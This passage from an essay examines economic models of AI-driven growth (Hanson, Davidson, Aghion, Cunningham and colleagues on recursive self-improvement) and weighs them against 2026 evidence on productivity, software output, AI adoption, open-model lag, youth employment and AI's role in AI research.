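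He also tried leaving some jobs to people. If human work keeps a weight of 5%, the doubling time is 27 months instead of 18. This slows growth without capping it, because the production equation here has a σ of exactly 1, so no task is a true weak link. People's share of income would fall to a fifth of what it was, but output would grow fivefold in a little over five years. Wages would then be back at their old level and still rising.

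Hanson called his figures conservative because technology in the model improves at a fixed rate. When he let it improve with experience instead, moving less than one percentage point of labour's weight to machines cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. Moving one full point left the model with no steady growth rate. Because such small changes alter the results so much, the model is better evidence for the direction of the change in growth than for its size. In the same paper, he noted that his extrapolation of past growth modes gave a median date of about 2025 for an economy that doubles every year or two. That date has passed without such a jump.

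In the model, computers get cheaper until they are worth using in one job after another, with no single moment at which somebody invents machine intelligence. Trammell and Korinek show that machines could still become worth using if they stopped getting cheaper, because rising wages would eventually make even an expensive robot worth buying. Allen uses the same logic to explain why spinning machines paid for themselves first in high-wage Britain.

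Wages after that are much harder to predict. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If immigrants have exactly the same skills as existing workers, wages return to their original level once there is enough equipment for the larger workforce. If their skills differ, the two groups gain from trading with each other, and total wages rise. But wages can also fall if investors stop buying the equipment that people work with. For example, a farmer who has just bought a tractor won't buy a new horse-drawn plough, so his remaining horses get less done than they could have with one.

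### Machines that do the research

Automated production makes more of what people already know how to make, but automated research would also expand that knowledge. It could restore the feedback Kremer proposed, in which more people had more ideas and those ideas made it possible to feed more people.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether the world economy could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. In Roodman's data, growth first passed 0.03% in about 5000 BC, 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. By Davidson's account, higher output led to more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. He argues that falling birth rates broke this feedback in about 1880, and that growth in the leading economies has been steady since. If AI systems could do research as well as people, companies would respond to higher output by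 building more of them, and the additional systems would have more ideas, restoring the feedback.

This account explains both why growth once accelerated and why the acceleration stopped, so it is a good answer to anyone who assumes that a century of steady growth must continue. But it depends on ancient growth figures, which are weak evidence. Davidson considered many objections, including that no industry has yet grown explosively and that a few tasks might be hard to automate. The economists in the survey he relied on all thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100, although nobody had asked them about AI. He concluded that explosive growth was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was also plausible.

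The main objection is that discoveries may get harder to make. In Aghion and colleagues' model, once machines do all the research, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to A^φ, where A now stands for the stock of knowledge. The exponent φ plays the same role as B in Roodman's equation, so growth explodes if φ is above 0. If φ is below 0, growth slows down even though research is fully automated. They compare research to fishing in a pond, where AI may be better at catching fish but can't add more of them.

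They allow that AI would avoid one of the difficulties. Human scientists spend longer and longer learning earlier discoveries before they can add to them, and a machine might absorb far more of that knowledge at once. If σ is 1, runaway growth is also possible even if machines do only half of the tasks in both production and research, as long as new ideas raise output strongly enough. If σ is below 1, machines must do every task.

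Physical limits could constrain even a superintelligence. The laws of thermodynamics limit how efficient a power station can be, and if the economy can't do without electricity, even unlimited thinking won't make output unlimited. Incentives could also be a problem. If each invention makes the last one obsolete almost at once, a company that has to pay human researchers may never earn back what it spends on them.

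Past research seems to show that ideas get harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, companies have needed more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* argues that this evidence doesn't settle the question, because entrepreneurs may replace a product that has become difficult to improve with a new one that still has room for improvement. If people kept finding new products this way, automated research would have a better chance of outrunning diminishing returns, even as each existing product became harder to improve.

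*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds links between different kinds of research. Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips help researchers write software. Higher output also pays for more research of every kind. Growth explodes if the technological and financial feedback together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent it if machines take over new tasks fast enough, the same condition as in the footnote on weak links.

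*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review column by the same economists, gives one reason to take the link through money seriously. The world's stock of computing power for AI has doubled every seven months since 2022. But the six years begin only once software research is fully automated, so the simulation can't show how near that point is.

### How strong the feedback is now

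Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure the feedback inside AI companies. A better AI model helps researchers find better training methods, which produce a more capable model from the same number of chips. The economists ask whether this feedback could keep speeding up AI progress if companies stopped adding people and chips. Fully automating research would not guarantee continued acceleration, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last.

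Their test multiplies three numbers and checks whether the product is above 1.

- The return to research is how much training efficiency grows for each 1% of growth in research effort. Efficiency here means how little computing a company needs to train a model to a given level. Effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so they put the return at 1.
- The effect of efficiency on ability uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, which enters the product as 6.5.
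- The effect of ability on research is how much each extra point on the index raises research productivity.

The product exceeds 1 only if an extra point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. One point is the difference between Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

The economists have only a rough estimate of the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made software engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% a point, which the economists think is probably too high because it relies on staff judging their own work.

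At 9%, each point of ability leads to about 0.6 of a further point. That is like a k of 0.6 in Yudkowsky's feedback argument, which is too low for the feedback to sustain itself but still multiplies an initial gain by 2.5. The 9% is an average, so the recent figure could be higher. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the latest figure would be about 19% a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

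In a note for METR (2026), a research group that evaluates advanced AI models, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The finding that the feedback falls short is the best available estimate, but a different survey or a few more models could reverse it.

The acceleration could also start and then fade. Suppose that training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process became free, the total cost would only halve. Experiments also need chips as well as ideas, and OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for work other than final training runs. If AI researchers have to wait for chips, further improvements in their ability will help less and less.

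Even a lasting acceleration might be narrow. AI systems could become extremely good at training AI, mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, without becoming much better at running a hospital or a building site. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. The growth claim requires a broad one, because better programming alone would not fix the weak links in the rest of the economy.

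### A third transition or a break

The models disagree less about how economies work than about what will remain scarce.

| Model | What limits growth | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | Tasks that machines haven't yet taken over | The industrial era continues, with growth rising late or slowly |
| Hanson | Diminishing returns to all inputs together | Growth jumps about tenfold and then stays steady |
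| Trammell and Korinek, with fixed land | Natural resources | Growth jumps more than tenfold and then stays steady |
| Davidson and colleagues | Diminishing returns to research, which feedback can outweigh | Growth keeps accelerating |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Diminishing returns to AI research, which feedback doesn't yet outweigh | AI progress doesn't yet sustain its own acceleration |

Hanson's model most closely resembles a third transition like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, since growth moves from one steady rate to a much higher one. Its tenfold jump is still far smaller than the 60-fold and 250-fold jumps he found in history. Models in which growth never settles at a steady rate break with the industrial era, though anyone who accepts Roodman's curve could call them a return to the earlier pattern. Jones and Tonetti describe neither a third transition nor a break,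 because they treat AI as the latest in a line of farm and factory machines.

In these models, growth continues as before or jumps depending on whether people remain essential to some task the economy can't do without. If they do, and σ is below 1, that task limits growth in the whole economy. If they don't, diminishing returns determine whether growth settles at a higher rate or keeps rising. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, traces economists' disagreement to the closely related question of whether AI helps produce new knowledge at all. We can't settle either question from the agricultural or industrial revolutions, because people were essential throughout both.

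In one respect, an economy that no longer needs people would resemble farming more than industry. Industrial workers eventually became richer because output grew faster than their numbers. In Hanson's model, investors keep building machine workers as long as each one earns more than it costs, so the number of machines grows faster than output and each machine earns less over time. Farmers multiplied in much the same way, and most stayed close to subsistence while landowners lived on rent. People who owned machines would live on the machines' earnings as landowners lived on rent, while people who owned nothing would have to compete for work at a machine's wage.

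## What AI's spread up to 2026 shows

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Four years later, many people use AI at work, but no system does most of the mental work that employers pay for. The four claims are about a more powerful technology than this, but the record so far is still useful for testing some of their assumptions, such as those about how fast companies adopt AI, whether rivals catch up with the leader, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

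### Growth in the United States

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, its fastest pace in three years. Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) attributes the latest upward revision to consumer spending and business investment, mostly in AI. But building a data centre adds to output whether or not anyone later finds a good use for it. The investment shows that companies expect AI to be profitable, but it doesn't show that AI has made anyone more productive.

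Even this pace is ordinary by the standards of the growth claim. An economy growing 4.3% a year would double in about 16 years, close to the 15-year doubling time of Hanson's industrial mode.

Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, is a better place to look for AI's effects. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the same quarter, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Over the year to that quarter, it rose by 2.1%. It has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. So productivity is growing faster than in the 2010s, but growth in the latest year was no higher than the average for a period that began three years before ChatGPT's release.

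Four Federal Reserve economists reached a similar view before the third-quarter figures came out. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. They still expect large and lasting effects eventually.

The quarterly figures are also revised substantially after publication. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put second-quarter productivity growth at 1.4%, and the Bureau raised this to 2.1% two months later. Quartz (2026) reported that the Bureau had already cut the first-quarter figure from 0.8% to 0.3%. In early September, Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity in Q2* (2026) said productivity gains had "lost a bit of vigor", two months before the Bureau published the strong third-quarter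 figure. These numbers could easily include an AI effect of a few tenths of a percentage point that no one could detect.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said that AI had made no difference to productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than 0.5% a year.

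Other evidence is a little more favourable. In Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues' *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), American executives already report some gains, although measured gains lag behind perceived ones. Highfill and Samuels' *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (2026) compares industries and finds in its main model that AI raised productivity, but the result is less robust in another model.

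### More code than software

Programming shows AI's spread in more detail, because programmers took up AI early and each stage of their work leaves a record. They save changes in small batches called commits, submit completed work to colleagues for review in pull requests, and eventually package the finished program as a release that other people can install.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

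| What the economists counted | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers wrote 17 times as much code and released 30% more software. Some of the gap may come from code that is longer without being better. Demirer and colleagues attribute much of it to weak links, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, so extra code adds little without extra reviewing. Nobody knows whether that value holds outside software. If it held between tasks across the whole economy, machines that did 90% of the tasks for free would raise output about 22-fold, compared with 100-fold at an elasticity of 0.5.

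The effect shrank again when the software reached customers. Developers have added many more new apps to the Apple and Chrome stores since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four stores the economists studied. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where AI might be more valuable.

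The extra work appears to be real at one company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026). Managers there set a public target of doubling output with AI, which gave developers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces to look busier. Instead, the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and output rose when each developer began to use AI rather than when managers announced the target. Pull requests per developer doubled only after about nine months with the tool. The researchers note that none of their checks measures what the new code accomplishes.

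These results are the best direct evidence so far for the weak-link models, but the bottleneck did not stop better tools from leading to more software releases. Autocomplete alone raised releases by about 10%, while all three generations of tools together raised them by 30%. Over the same generations, the effect on commits rose from 40% to 180%, so the later stages of software production improved more slowly than the writing of code.

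### How many use it, and how much

Surveys of AI adoption give very different figures. Crane, Green and Soto (2025), in *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace*, found estimates from 5% to about 40% of firms in surveys taken within a short period, partly because the surveys asked different questions. The range is wider now. The US Census Bureau asks a very large sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Gowder, summarising a Federal Reserve note, gives a figure of about 18% for the end of 2025. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, gives an October 2026 figure for the largest firms that is more than twice as high. The 86% in the Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) comes from former participants in a Goldman Sachs training programme, who are probably keener on AI than most business owners.

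| Who answered | When | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US firms of all sizes (Census Bureau) | End of 2025 | About 18% |
| US firms with 250 or more employees (Census Bureau) | October 2026 | 40.7% |
| Firms in four countries (Yotzov and colleagues) | Published February 2026 | 69% |
| Small businesses in the Goldman Sachs programme | August 2026 | 86% |

Even the Census series is hard to compare over time, because the Bureau changed its question. Until late 2025 it asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and the share of firms using it rose from 3–5% in late 2023 to 7–13% in September 2025, depending on firm size. In November 2025 it began to ask about any business function, and the figures jumped, so the jump isn't evidence of growth. The figures under the new question have risen steadily since February 2026, though, and a September 2025 chart that seemed to show large companies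 turning away from AI now looks like a false alarm.

All of these surveys count a firm as an AI user even if only one employee asks a chatbot one question. Most firms use AI much less heavily than the adoption rates might suggest. The executives in the four-country survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and only 15% of the businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully integrated it into their main operations.

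A fair comparison with electricity also needs a measure of intensity. In 1900, about 17 years after American factories first installed electric motors, they got less than 5% of their power from them. Executives' 1.5 hours of AI use a week is just under 4% of their working time, assuming a 40-hour week, and they reached that level in little more than three years. The comparison is rough, because working hours and factory power are different measures, and using AI for an hour is a much smaller change than rebuilding a factory. On these figures, though, the early stage of adoption has gone about five times as fast for AI. That is some evidence against applying the old lags to AI unchanged, but it isn't evidence about how long the slow part, the reorganisation of work, will take. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of decades is mainly about that part.

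### Four months behind

The evidence on know-how supports the spread claim. An open model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. By comparison, Slater got his water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island nearly 20 years after Richard Arkwright had done the same in Derbyshire.

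AI methods spread when researchers change employers, when companies publish papers, and when rivals train a model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. A rival can also learn a good deal just from hearing that something works. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and kept most of the method secret. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open model of similar ability, with a paper explaining how to train it. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used distillation.

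AI use has also spread between countries. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written code in the work of 170,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and found that the American lead over other countries was modest and shrinking.

The cost of hardware works against AI's spread. Carollo and colleagues report that training a leading model can take tens of thousands of linked processors, and that a handful of companies dominate training in the United States. The rush to build data centres has also raised the price of parts such as memory chips, so a newcomer pays more for machines than the leaders did, even if the model is free to download.

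Few customers have adopted the open models, either. In a March 2026 poll, fewer than 6% of American consumers who used AI used an open model, and the figure for businesses was similar. But open models are gaining quickly on services that let programmers switch between models, which may be an early sign of a wider change.

A short lag is reassuring only while progress continues at its present pace. If AI research became ten times as fast and rivals still needed four months to copy a method, the leader would be ahead by more than three years of progress at today's pace. But the lag might also shrink, since AI could help followers copy. We can't tell from today's lag which effect would be larger.

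### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence of displacement comes from payroll records. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford studied data from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. There was no such decline among older workers in the same jobs. In an August 2026 update, they put the relative decline for young workers at 19% but found no widespread displacement.

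Critics note that the decline began in late 2022, after interest rates had risen steeply and as technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic stopped hiring. The Stanford economists tried to remove such effects by comparing workers within the same firm. But a firm that cuts back often stops recruiting beginners first, and if it does so mainly in programming, the comparison would not remove the effect. Adoption figures support the critics on the early part of the decline. In late 2023, a year after it began, only 3–5% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce anything. Software companies used it more than others, so AI could explain some of the early fall, but hardly all of it. The widening since 2025 is harder to explain by interest rates that rose in 2022.

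Other studies found different results. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect on pay or hours in Danish records up to 2024. Highfill and Samuels associate AI with a shift towards younger and less educated workers, nearly the opposite of the Stanford result, although they compared whole industries rather than people. Carollo and colleagues accept that AI has had some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, but call the overall effect small and mixed. Of the business owners in the Goldman Sachs survey who used AI, 84% said it had not changed the size of their workforce, 6% had cut jobs and 5% had added them.

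Job counts could be misleading, as they were for the handloom weavers, whose numbers held up for a decade after their pay had collapsed. American hourly pay, adjusted for prices, rose by 1.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. But productivity rose by 2.1%, and workers received 53.0% of what businesses produced, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Output also grew faster than wages in early industrial Britain. A low labour share has many possible causes, including high profits unrelated to AI, and one year of data is very little evidence. But if AI does start to displace people on a large scale, the effect may well appear in the labour share before it appears in the unemployment figures.

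### AI in AI research

Yudkowsky's objection depends on AI taking over the inventing, and the obvious place to look for that is at the companies that build AI. Google said in 2026 that 75% of its new code was generated by AI and approved by engineers, up from more than 25% in late 2024. In an internal Anthropic study, staff estimated that their productivity had risen by a large amount, and the number of merged pull requests per engineer also rose. *Vibe Coding* (2026) points out that such figures measure the volume of output rather than productivity.

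People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers worked on their own long-standing projects, with AI allowed on some tasks and forbidden on others. They believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. The trial was small and used early-2025 tools, so the slowdown has probably not lasted, but the programmers' misjudgment is a good reason not to rely on staff surveys.

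Two companies have since published measures of research in particular. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. In the same month, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities and had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Both measures come from the companies themselves, which gain from looking advanced.

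Anthropic has also reported finding no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. That is consistent with AI doing 26% of the research, because even if AI did that share instantly, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast, and less than that if people had to check the results. But AI's share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, so the absence of a doubling in 2026 is weak evidence about the pace in 2028.

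There are few independent tests, and their results are less favorable. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original authors judged the research and rejected both pieces. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that the agents were better at running experiments than at working out what they showed.

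AI has gone further in mathematics. Carollo and colleagues cite the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow, as an example of AI speeding up research. A proof is either right or wrong, and people or programs can check it line by line, but most research on AI has no such test. For now, people choose the questions and judge the answers, so AI is still closer to a very good instrument than to the independent inventor in Yudkowsky's argument. The share of work left to people is falling fast enough that this could change within a few years.

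### Forecasts that have failed

Hanson expected the economy to enter a new growth mode fairly soon, but in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he estimated that AI research would take at least a century, and perhaps several, to reach human-level AI. He thought the AI boom at the time looked much like those of the 1960s and 1990s, when demonstrations had also impressed people. He also argued that progress in computing comes in many small steps, so a field only halfway to its goal is very unlikely to cover the rest in five years.

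Hanson's comparison of the current AI boom with earlier ones no longer holds. None of the earlier booms produced AI companies with revenues in the tens of billions of dollars, or enough investment to show up in national growth figures. He may have been right that AI advances in small steps, because it has improved fairly steadily since 2019 without one decisive breakthrough, but steady progress can still be fast. The century he predicted has 93 years left, so nobody has refuted his date, only one of his main reasons for it.

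Hanson used past growth to estimate a median date of about 2025 for a much faster economy, which was too early. The date he got from past AI research now looks far too late. Both estimates were outside views based on similar past cases, but they differed by a century or more, which illustrates Yudkowsky's complaint about reference classes.

Erdil also underestimated AI's commercial success. In a 2025 podcast by Epoch AI, where he then worked, he recalled predicting in late 2023 that the leading AI companies might earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year in about ten years. By August 2026, the press was reporting annualized revenue of more than $40 billion for OpenAI and more than $65 billion for Anthropic. He had expected growth to slow as the companies got bigger, but it hardly did. He had also been too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics.

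### Forecasts still open

Nothing since 2022 has settled whether Erdil was right to give a 14% chance that the industrial mode will end within about 40 years. Ordinary growth figures are only weak evidence against an early end, since he expected little warning of one. The evidence from AI itself is clearly stronger than he allowed in 2022. If that evidence is three times as likely in a world near the end of the industrial mode as in one far from it, the chance rises to about a third. If it is six times as likely, the chance rises to about half. Whether the true factor is two, six or more is a matter of judgement, and reasonable people who follow the same news disagree widely.

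Erdil and his colleague Matthew Barnett did so in the podcast. Erdil said it would take about 35 years for growth to exceed 5% for a couple of years in a row, and Barnett said 10 to 15. Neither doubted that AI would become very good at mathematics and programming. Erdil thought this mattered less than whether AI could carry out plans and adapt when something went wrong, as nearly every working adult does. He said Claude had needed 72 hours to get through an early cave in a Pokémon game, although it knew the published walkthroughs. Agents now finish several days' research work, and even though they have help, this is evidence against his doubts about that ability. Barnett was only 70–80% sure that AI as capable as people at everything would bring growth of 30% a year.

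The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, asked in 2026 when AI would outperform a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests, said 2047. Both forecasts fall well short of Hanson's century but well beyond the few years that many people inside the AI companies expect. The Institute warns that recent test results suggest its experts are underestimating progress.

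Hanson's advice about such surveys still applies. He noticed that the dates researchers gave for most people losing their jobs were about twice as far away as the dates they gave for computers being able to do almost everything. Some gap is reasonable, because companies take time to adopt what works. But if the answers depend so much on the wording, the researchers probably haven't worked out a view on either question.

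### A slow start or a lasting pattern

Suppose that AI adds 0.1 percentage points to productivity growth in its first year. If that contribution doubles every year, it reaches 0.4 points in the third year and 1.6 in the fifth. If it rises by 0.1 points a year, it reaches 0.3 and 0.5. The difference in the third year is too small to detect in figures that the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises by 0.7 points for a single quarter, but the difference in the fifth is obvious. Four years after ChatGPT's release, with most firms using AI lightly or not at all, the United States may be on either path.

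Productivity can even fall before it rises. World Commerce Review's *What will AI mean for the labour market?*, a speech by a Federal Reserve official, cites evidence that manufacturers lose money at first while they retrain people and rearrange the work, and gain more later if they persist. We would therefore expect disappointing early results whether or not a technology will later transform the economy.

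AI also changes while economists are measuring its effects. A study of office workers in 2024 tested tools that few of them would choose today, and by the time economists have several years of data on agents, AI companies may be selling something else. Steam engines and electric motors improved while people were adopting them too, but over decades rather than months.

Software data may answer the question before national figures do. If human review is holding releases back, AI that can review code reliably should make releases grow faster than commits, whereas so far commits have grown faster. If releases keep lagging as the tools improve, better AI alone probably can't fix the weak links.
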